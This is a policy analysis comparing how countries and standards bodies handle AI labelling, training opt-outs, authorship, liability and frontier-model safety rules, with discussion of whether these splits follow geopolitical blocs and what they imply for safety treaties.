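Some conflicts between AI laws concern only how to comply, such as which field in a file identifies a picture as AI-made, or how website owners refuse to let their content be used for AI training. If two countries accept the same technical standard, engineers can build one system for both, even where the laws differ in other ways. But most of these standards are voluntary, so their effect depends on how laws use them.

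### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A government can make a standard compulsory, as China did for AI labels. HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025) notes that regulators issued the labelling measures together with the mandatory national standard and a guide to the codes that identify providers, about six months before the duties began.

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements, for example that high-risk systems be suitably accurate and robust, and European standards bodies write the details. If a company follows the resulting standard, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method but must show that it works. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks a finished standard against the Act. The presumption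 begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

American states can refer to standards too. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

World trade law also favours international standards over national ones. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless these would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Peru used this rule against the EU in 2002. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly around Europe, while an international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for others. Peru won, and the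 EU changed its rule.

The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a medical scanner with AI inside. Its application to a chatbot on a website is much less clear, because a chatbot looks more like a service. A government could also argue that an international AI standard protects safety or fundamental rights too weakly.

### The main standards bodies

| Body | Who decides | Main AI work by late 2026 | Legal force |
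|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint ISO and IEC committee** | National standards bodies, with one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | None unless a law or contract refers to it |
| **European committee for the AI Act** | European national standards bodies | EN 18286 on quality management | Presumption of conformity after the Commission's review |
| **China's cybersecurity standards committee** | Chinese experts under government supervision | GB 45438-2025 on AI labels | Mandatory |
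| **US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** | A federal agency, after public consultation | AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, though some state laws refer to it |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up their joint AI committee in 2017. By December 2020, it had published six standards and had 31 participating and 16 observing members, according to ISO. ISO now credits it with 59 standards that support the UN's development goals. An American body runs its secretariat, but rival powers work together in the wider ISO/IEC system. China, Russia, the United States and India were all participating members of the parent committee when it met in São Paulo in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026).

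The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and review its work. Auditors can certify that a company follows it. But the standard covers how a company manages AI and sets no test for a particular model, so two companies with the same certificate could sell very different products.

The European committee could not simply adopt this work. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith attributes the committee's delays partly to AI Act requirements that international standards did not cover, and partly to limited resources and the need for consensus among an unusually large membership. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025), which oversee the committee, allowed it to skip the final vote on a standard if the result of the earlier consultation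 was positive. Remaining comments would have to wait for the next version.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists EN 18286 as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in effect from 14 October. By then, delays in the voluntary standards process had already helped to postpone the EU's binding high-risk rules.

China's cybersecurity committee, TC260, moved from voluntary guidance to a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* describes earlier guidelines under which a file's metadata recorded the provider, the time and a content number. The guidelines also recommended watermarks that software could recover from any five seconds of a video, which remain optional under the mandatory standard. A separate Chinese committee follows the ISO and IEC work.

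NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Both suggest ways to find and reduce risks, but neither sets a minimum standard that a company must meet. The Texas defence names the supplement and also accepts other recognised frameworks, so a company may be able to rely on an international standard instead.

### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and the BBC. It publishes a specification for content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from. An AI image generator can create and attach them as follows:

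1. The software writes statements about the picture, for example that a trained model generated it on a certain date.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds the hash to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate from a separate authority connects the key to the company.
4. The software stores the signed record, called a manifest, in the file.

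A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the hashes differ, someone changed the picture after the company signed it. The software also checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. When someone edits the picture, software that supports C2PA can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so viewers can follow the file's history.

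A valid signature shows who vouched for the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. A dishonest company with a trusted certificate could sign a claim that an AI-generated picture came from a camera. The signature also usually identifies a company or device, not the person who typed the prompt. C2PA has moved identity outside its core specifications, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

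Like other metadata, content credentials are easy to remove. Many platforms delete them when users upload files, and anyone can strip them with free software. The file then looks as if it never had credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) covers authentic pictures as well as AI-made ones, which helps because a picture without an AI mark may still be AI-made. A company can also keep a copy of the manifest online and put a watermark in the picture that links to it, but this fails if someone destroys the watermark.

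### Chinese and European marks in one file

C2PA content credentials use the IPTC field that identifies AI-made pictures, and they can supply the signed metadata that the EU code on labelling calls for. A company that relies on the code also needs a watermark, which content credentials do not supply.

The Chinese label is stored in a different part of the file from the C2PA manifest. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* explains that the label uses XMP, a common metadata format, with separate field names that TC260 controls. Copying those fields into the C2PA manifest would not be enough, because a platform in Shanghai would look for them in XMP.

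When the platform adds its own name, as Chinese law requires, it could sign a second manifest to record the change. Viewers in Paris would see a trusted history only if their software accepted the platform's certificate. Two companies can therefore use the same format and still disagree about whose signatures to trust. The content number in the Chinese label also has limited value abroad, because no globally recognised system numbers individual pieces of content, as IPTC points out.

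ISO is considering C2PA's specification under a fast-track procedure, according to Truth Vouch (2026), a company that sells content certification. If the specification became an ISO standard, lawmakers could cite it more easily and any argument under the WTO agreement would be stronger, though that agreement might not cover labelling rules for online services.

### Why opt-outs had no agreed format

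The EU's text and data mining exception lets copyright owners opt out of AI training, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. An appeals court in Hamburg held that software must be able to find, interpret and apply the opt-out reliably, according to the law firm Garrigues. Under that test, a sentence in a website's terms might not count. The case then went to Germany's top civil court.

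Many web publishers use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away from some or all of a site. The rules usually name individual crawlers, so publishers have to update the list as new ones appear. The rules are also better suited to controlling whether pages are collected than how they are used afterwards. A newspaper might welcome a crawler that builds a search index but object if the same pages are used to train a chatbot.

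In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to solve this problem by defining a vocabulary of preferences and ways to attach them to web content. The group's charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement, registries of preferences and audits of training.

The group expected to finish by September 2025, but its final call for comments brought fundamental objections. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains the main objection, that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use it to rank pages, translate text and correct spelling, so a newspaper that refused all "AI" might disappear from search results. The next proposal distinguished training, AI output and search, but "AI output" also drew criticism. By March 2026 the group had removed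 many contentious terms and was aiming for a minimal version, according to IETF (2026).

At the group's April meeting, participants argued over whether a website's terms of use should override its machine-readable preferences. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record one objection that the IETF had no mandate to rank legal documents, and another that a draft passage relied too heavily on American legal ideas. Participants also disagreed about chatbots that retrieve live pages. Some said these chatbots were taking readers from small publishers, while another thought limits on using published information were contrary to the open web. Open Future (2026), to which one of the vocabulary's editors belongs, had already called the two sides' positions on this category "irreconcilable".

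The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) therefore had only two categories. A site that allows search but refuses training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. Even these definitions lacked consensus, and the draft lets recipients decide whether to follow a preference. In July, Cullen International had found that none of 14 jurisdictions had a fully operational, mandatory opt-out. The main difficulty was disagreement over what publishers should be able to refuse, rather than the format.

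### Four companies choose a signal

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a common robots.txt signal for sites to opt out of AI training. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the file's existing grammar and adds a name for a purpose, which a site enters where it would normally name a crawler. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. But in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) expects it could become the usual method, because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027.

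The signal may be a modest case of the Brussels effect. Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI promise to respect robots.txt and later IETF versions that prove workable, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). 久遠 (2026) reports in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論* that Google described the new signal as consistent with that code and with requests from publishers and regulators. American websites will be able to use the signal too, even if a court would have called the training fair use. However, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support as voluntary, so OpenAI could withdraw that support outside Europe.

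Suppose a newspaper wants to appear in search results but refuses both training and chatbot summaries of its live pages.

| The newspaper's preference | IETF draft of August 2026 | The four companies' signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow search** | Yes, with its own category | No setting |
| **Refuse training** | Yes, with its own category | Yes |
| **Refuse live summaries** | No separate category | Only in part, because each company applies the signal differently |

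The last row varies by company. At Google, the signal will also stop Gemini from using the pages to support its answers, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will stop treating two older signals as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will need to switch.

A signal in robots.txt also applies to a website rather than a work, so a novelist can refuse training on her own site but cannot edit the file on a pirate site that hosts her book. The Commission is therefore studying a registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprints. It is also negotiating a list of opt-out formats, which it plans to review at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) argues for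 international standards instead of European mandates. A European list could help authors whom robots.txt leaves out, but companies might then have to read formats used nowhere else.

### Who takes part, and when they agree

People often say that engineers can agree where governments cannot. The IETF should be a good place to test this, because people take part as individuals and countries have no votes. Its July 2026 meeting in Vienna had 1,224 participants on site and 555 online, from 77 countries or economies (IETF, 2026). In a 2025 survey of the wider IETF community, 53 percent of respondents came from industry, 22 percent from academia, 9 percent from civil society and 8 percent from government.

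Those figures cover all of the IETF's work. Cooper reports that people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were active in the AI preferences group, while OpenAI contributed little. Engineers in the group had much the same dispute about readers and control that publishers and AI companies have had in court. According to IETF slides, the chairs had seen apparent convergence before many new participants joined, so some of the early agreement was due to those participants' absence. The four companies then agreed on a signal for training, where the definitions were closest to settled, and left out search.

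Civil-liberties groups have a different complaint. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) warns that restrictions on automated access threaten useful tools for finding, preserving and analysing information. If crawler operators treated a preference as a ban, a university archive could lose access that copyright law allows.

Engineers seem to agree more easily when nobody gains much from one format over another, as with the metadata field for AI-made pictures. Even then, a format's legal effect depends on each country's law. The same refusal to allow AI training could make copying unlawful in Germany but would not remove the copyright exception in Singapore, and it would not entitle the owner to payment in either country. Similarly, a common metadata field does not determine whether an advertisement needs a visible label.

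### When national standards compete

Rival standards can prolong a split. In 2003 China announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard. Foreign manufacturers would have needed to work with selected Chinese companies to obtain the technology. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after the United States objected, and ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. Chinese regulators later expected phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI anyway, so manufacturers sold phones there that supported both systems.

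After the Wi-Fi dispute, products worked everywhere even though the standards still differed. The same could happen with AI labels, because a company can add China's metadata fields alongside a C2PA manifest at little cost. That would help companies comply but give them less reason to press governments for a single format.

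## Do the splits line up with geopolitical blocs?

Trade deals, lawsuits and technical standards can make some AI rules more similar, but they would have much less effect if governments chose their rules by geopolitical bloc. If blocs do shape AI law, allies should agree with each other, and differ from rival blocs, on authorship, training, liability and labelling. The idea fails if allies agree with each other no more often than with their rival, or if they agree on only one of the four subjects.

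### Seven jurisdictions and four questions

The first camp consists of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, because the United States has defence treaties with the other three countries and most EU members. China is the rival camp. India works with both camps and belongs to neither. A dash in the table means no ruling or law described so far gives a clear enough answer.

| | Can detailed prompts alone earn copyright in a picture? | Can owners stop companies from training on lawfully obtained works? | Can someone injured by AI software sue without proving carelessness? | Must a hotel's realistic AI-made video carry a visible label? |
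|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **EU** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **United Kingdom** | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| **Japan** | Yes | No | – | – |
| **South Korea** | – | – | – | Yes |
| **China** | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| **India** | Yes | No | – | Yes |

Some of these answers are much firmer than others. The EU's answers on liability and labelling come from legislation, but its answer on authorship comes from low-ranking courts in Prague and Munich. Japan's answer on authorship rests on official guidance, and India's answer on training rests on the Delhi court's interim ruling. The American "yes" on liability comes from one trial judge's early decision to treat the Character.AI app as a product. China's "no" comes from a Hangzhou court's decision to treat a chatbot as a service, in a case where nobody was hurt.

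Agreement is the share of pairs of jurisdictions that give the same answer. Four members of the American camp have an answer on authorship, which makes six pairs. The United States differs from the other three, which agree with each other, so three of the six pairs match.

| | Authorship | Training | Liability | Labelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Within the American camp** | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 19 (42%) |
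| **American camp and China** | 3 of 4 | None | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| **American camp and India** | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | None | 2 of 4 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| **China and India** | 1 of 1 | None | None | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Across all the camps, 14 of 24 comparisons match, or 58 percent, compared with 42 percent within the American camp. Random answers would match about half the time, so neither figure suggests a bloc. The EU matches China on two of the three questions both have answered, but matches the United States on only one of four. Liability is the only subject that fits the prediction, and that result rests on three answers.

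China has no partner in the table, so these figures cannot show whether countries close to Beijing copy its rules.

### Changing one answer

The American answer on training is doubtful because the court in *Ross* ruled against the company. If American owners could generally refuse, agreement within the American camp would rise from 8 to 9 of 19, or 47 percent. The figure for the American camp and China would stay at 50 percent, because China has no answer on training. Adding one would not change that, since the American camp splits two against two on this question and China would match two members whatever it decided.

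China's answer on authorship makes more difference. Some lawyers think Chinese courts now demand proof of substantive creative control. If the courts came to hold that prompts alone are never enough, China would match only the United States on authorship, and its agreement with the American camp would fall from 5 to 3 of 10. The table would lean towards the bloc hypothesis, at 30 percent against 42. Because changing one cell can reverse the result, the table is weak evidence for anything more specific than the absence of a strong pattern.

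### Two surveys of copyright law

Cullen International's July 2026 survey of 14 jurisdictions reports that Chinese guidelines for courts recognise copyright in AI-assisted work where a person contributed original input through prompts, settings and later editing.

The same survey found that only the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States explicitly allow training on copyrighted works. Three of the four are in the American camp, but Australia, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Taiwan, which also have close security ties with Washington, do not explicitly allow it. Of the 28 possible pairs among these eight jurisdictions, 13 match (three pairs that both allow training and ten that both do not), or 46 percent. Pairing each of the eight with each of the other six in the survey (Brazil, China, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa) gives 28 matches in 48, or 58 percent, so the allies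 match each other less often than they match the rest. The calculation is crude, since "does not explicitly allow" covers bans, unfinished debates and silence, but the result is consistent with the table.

The other survey comes from CEIMIA, an AI policy centre in Montreal, which looked at 22 jurisdictions in 2025, 13 of them in detail. In *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy*, Mazzi and Di Lazzaro found that the vast majority reserve copyright for human authors, whatever their politics. They consider Japan and Singapore permissive on training, and Israel relatively so. They treat American law as unsettled, whereas Cullen International counts it as permitting training. The two surveys appeared about a year apart, but *Bartz* and *Kadrey* have not settled the matter for the whole country, so the more cautious reading is still defensible.

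China is harder to classify. The paper calls its approach to training "flexible" and, in the next sentence, its legal regime "particularly stringent". Both descriptions have a basis. China's copyright statute has a closed list of exceptions that does not include training, and rules from 2023 make providers responsible for ensuring that their data infringes nobody's rights, but the Hangzhou court favoured leniency. Leaving China's cell empty seems safer than choosing between the two descriptions.

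Both surveys deal only with copyright, so they cannot check the answers on liability or labelling.

### Agreements that cross the camps

China and the EU both require businesses to label realistic AI-made videos, although they disagree about much of what those videos may contain. Neither has a constraint like the US First Amendment. Domestic constitutional law explains the split over labelling better than alliances do, especially since India and South Korea also require labels and Britain does not.

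The United States and its allies are evenly divided over AI training on copyrighted work, a question American AI companies care a great deal about. Japan allows it by statute, and the United States allows it through individual court decisions that later rulings may not follow. Singapore also allows it, as does the Delhi court provisionally. Britain and the EU, two of the closest US partners, let copyright owners refuse.

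There are also disagreements within single rows of the table. In the EU, the Munich ruling on memorised songs is in some tension with Szpunar's more permissive view of training. Member states have also implemented the EU's data mining exception differently. According to Mazzi and Di Lazzaro, Slovenia's version does not expressly treat freely available web pages as lawfully accessed, which could put developers there at a disadvantage.

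Chinese courts were divided before image generators became popular. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court denied copyright in a report that software had generated automatically. Months later, a court in Shenzhen protected a financial article written by Tencent's software because of the choices Tencent's staff had made. The human contribution differed between the two cases, as it did between *Thaler* and *Li*, so the facts explain part of the division.

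In the United States, the conflict is between levels of government, and President Trump wants to challenge state AI laws in court. The US answer on authorship in the table comes from a federal agency, while the answer on labelling comes from California. If the last question had been about embedded labels, which California requires, the state's answer would have matched China's.

### Who signs what

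Governments also choose sides openly, by joining treaties and organisations or staying out of them. Here the camps are easier to see.

| | Who joined or supported it | Notable absentees or opponents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe AI convention** | 21 signatories, including the US, EU, UK, Japan and Canada | China, India, South Korea, Brazil, Australia | Binding on members once in force |
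| **Paris summit declaration, 2025** | About 60 countries, including China, India, France and Japan | US, UK | None |
| **New Delhi Declaration, 2026** | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia | No major AI power | None |
| **UN scientific panel on AI** | 117 votes for its members, including China, Russia and many US allies | US, Paraguay | Advisory |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | US | A treaty, which China has ratified |
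| **Pax Silica** | 24 signatories, including the US, EU and Kazakhstan | China | None |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The signatories look like a Western bloc with a few additions, such as Uruguay. But signing does not bind a country to carry out a treaty. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists only one ratification by October 2026, from the EU. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

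The convention would leave much of the law on companies unchanged, even among its members. Each member can either apply its duties to private companies or address the risks through other appropriate measures. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, and the EU says it will meet its obligations through its existing AI Act. The convention has no rule on who owns an AI-made picture or whether companies may train AI on novels.

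Summit declarations show how quickly alignments can change. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a text that China endorsed. A year later all three endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the list of signatories in Greater Kashmir. The declaration was easy to endorse. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations backed the text, which contained no concrete commitments.

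Nine days before that endorsement, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the 40 members of a UN scientific panel that will report each year on AI's risks and opportunities. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the General Assembly vote as 117 to 2, with two abstentions. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while the EU welcomed it in a statement that Canada, Australia and South Korea joined. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. This was the only abstention that came from a geopolitical conflict, and it was not over AI policy.

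The United States still sent a White House adviser to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Delegations from 163 countries attended (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*).

The divide between geopolitical blocs is clearest in two newer organisations. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). By November there were 38 signatories, and China was the first to ratify (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation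 Agreement*, 2026). The American counterpart, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure.

However, Kazakhstan belongs to both organisations. Indonesia helped found the Chinese one and has also promised the United States not to discriminate against American digital services. Brazil is another founder, yet its Senate has approved a bill modelled partly on the EU's AI Act. Joining one organisation evidently doesn't commit a country to siding with that organisation's sponsor on every AI question.

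Many of these governments seem to want training, equipment and money more than a legal model. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, aimed at developing countries. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group in the consultations before the UN dialogue to rank building countries' capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. A country that wants computers and trained engineers has good reason to accept them from both sides, and neither Pax Silica nor China's organisation asks it to adopt a rule on authorship in return.

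### Drezner's argument about large markets

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that a government's power over global rules depends on the size of its market, according to a review by Bach (2007). Companies adapt to the largest markets, and smaller countries follow or lose business. In 2007 Drezner counted only the United States and the EU as great powers in this sense. He argued that effective global rules need a "bargaining core", meaning at least one deal that every great power prefers to no deal.

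| Great powers | Other countries | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **Agree** | Mostly accept | Global standards |
| **Agree** | Resist | Standards set by a club of rich countries, which press others to follow |
| **Disagree** | Line up behind one or the other | Rival standards, as with genetically modified food |
| **Disagree** | Hold scattered views | "Sham" standards that nobody can enforce, as with internet content |

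Domestic politics determines whether a bargaining core exists, meaning a set of agreements that every government involved prefers to no agreement. Companies that can't cheaply change their products or relocate will lobby their governments to reject a common rule, while those that can have little reason to fight it. TRIPS fits the theory well, since the United States and Europe agreed on strong intellectual property rights and much of the developing world went along reluctantly.

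China's market now makes it one of the great powers, and Drezner expected agreement to become harder as their number grew. Two powers make one pair, three powers make three pairs, and four powers make six. If each pair had a 70 percent chance of finding an acceptable deal, independently of the others, the chance of every pair succeeding would be 70 percent with two powers, 34 percent with three and 12 percent with four. The chance probably falls more slowly in practice, because governments that each agree with the EU are likely to agree with each other too.

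The difference between the last two rows of Drezner's typology matters most for AI. Rival standards require each great power to have followers, but on these four questions other countries don't consistently follow the same power. Britain agrees with the EU about training and with the United States about labels, while South Korea, like China, requires labels. The theory therefore predicts nominal agreements more readily than two competing legal systems, and the New Delhi Declaration looks very much like a nominal agreement.

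In the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (2007), Milton Mueller objects that Drezner leaves out people who do not work for governments. He estimates that Drezner's model works about 75 to 80 percent of the time but fails for the internet. European governments and part of the American government backed an alternative to TCP/IP, the protocols that now carry internet traffic. On Drezner's account, this disagreement should have produced rival standards. Engineers and companies spread TCP/IP anyway, and once enough networks used it, leaving became too expensive. When the EU later quarrelled with Washington over control of domain names, it did not build its own system.

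Bach adds that Drezner's evidence is thin, because there had been two great markets for only twenty or thirty years. It can also be hard to tell what a government really wanted except from what it eventually accepted, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

Mueller's objection also applies to the parts of AI law that companies can settle among themselves. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed without a treaty on a signal websites can use to refuse AI training. If most websites adopt it, a government that prefers another format will find it hard to require that format instead. But companies cannot decide among themselves whether an injured person must prove carelessness. Drezner's theory is a better guide to that question, and the EU and China, two of the three largest markets, currently seem to give opposite answers.

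## Do these splits say anything about cooperation on AI safety?

Some people argue that governments that can't agree on who owns an AI-made picture will never agree on limits for dangerous AI systems. They take the differences in authorship rules as proof that governments cannot coordinate on AI, and they expect limits on dangerous systems to be even harder to agree on because those limits affect national security.

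The first step is wrong to say that governments failed to negotiate a common rule on AI authorship, because they have not tried. Copyright is territorial, so the United States loses almost nothing when a Beijing court protects a picture that US law would not. The second step is right that limits on AI development would require governments to give up far more than a copyright rule would, but those limits could also prevent far more harm. The conclusion doesn't follow, because governments may ignore a small problem and still negotiate for years over a serious one.

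### How the two problems differ

| | Who owns an AI-made picture | Limits on dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Licence fees and the value of some products | Possibly mass deaths or loss of control over AI |
| **Decisive actors** | Courts and legislatures in every country | Mainly the US, China and a few companies |
| **Verification** | Hardly needed, since laws and rulings are public | Hard, since training happens inside private data centres |
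| **Cost of waiting** | Low, since a later law can settle the question | Possibly high, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded |
| **Who decides** | Mostly judges and copyright offices | Mostly presidents, ministers and security agencies |

The small number of decisive actors should help, but that number may soon grow. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. An agreement that restrained only the front-runners might therefore delay the spread of those capabilities only briefly. Presidents, unlike judges, can strike a deal at a summit, but a later president can abandon it just as quickly.

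Limits on dangerous systems may be a prisoners' dilemma. With the same illustrative payoffs as before, each country gets 3 a year while both keep strict limits and 1 a year while neither does. A country that secretly drops its limits gets 4 a year until the other finds out and drops its own. Over ten years, keeping the limits earns 30. Cheating undetected for *k* years earns 4*k* + (10 − *k*), which is more than 30 only if the cheating stays hidden for about seven years, so even slow inspections would deter it. But if a secret lead in AI were worth 25 in its first year, a country caught after one year would still earn 25 + 9 = 34, so inspectors would have to catch cheating within months.

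The incentive to cheat depends largely on who governments think a secret project would hurt. If they expect an uncontrolled system to endanger its own makers, they may gain less from cheating than from mutual restraint, and each side mainly needs reassurance that the other is holding back. Others expect whoever is ahead to win. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for a safety slowdown but also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

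### Treaties between countries with different commercial laws

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty created no inspectorate, so each side did its own monitoring, for example with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. The negotiators left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. At the time the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Berne Convention nor the weaker Universal Copyright Convention, so its publishers could translate American novels without permission.

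Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to cut production of CFCs, industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect on 1 January 1989, two months before the United States joined the Berne Convention. Each member reports every year how much of these gases it produces, imports and exports, and a secretariat checks the totals against the agreed limits. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay to comply.

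Scientists also check compliance with the protocol by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and they later traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, had a much worse start. It has no system for checking whether members comply. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The copyright split, meanwhile, had narrowed in 1973, when the Soviet Union joined the Universal Copyright Convention.

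These three treaties were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial and security cooperation go together. But they show that governments can cooperate on security before they settle commercial questions, and in these cases the ability to detect cheating mattered more than commercial cooperation did.

AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Satellites can find a large data centre, but satellite images can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors would need access to the building and its records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The plan is voluntary and covers one company, but inspectors under a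 treaty would need much the same access.

### Safety laws and compute thresholds

Without a treaty, governments have already written rules for the most capable models. Several laws cover models based on their training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| | Which models | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
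| **EU** | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model, reduce severe risks, secure it against theft | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California** | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
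| **New York** | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **China** | Public services that could influence opinion, with no compute threshold | Security assessment and registration | Four hours for major cybersecurity incidents, or one for critical infrastructure | Set by other laws |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. Both states place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code and both state laws call for large developers to write down how they assess catastrophic risks, so one document could probably be the basis for all three.

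By contrast, China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, so a dangerous experimental model could fall outside them. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 is closer to Western safety policy, but it is voluntary. It discusses loss of human control and AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons.

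The American threshold now looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure is comparable to California's threshold because both count the later stages of training.

A rough estimate puts such a model between the EU and American thresholds. Engineers often estimate training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of active parameters (those a model uses at a time) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that one series of Claude models has about 450 billion active parameters and was trained on about 60 tokens for each one. That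 makes 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would be about seven times the EU's threshold and about a quarter below the American one.

Anthropic would still have duties in California if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would have to report only on new models above it. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities are dangerous enough. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions.

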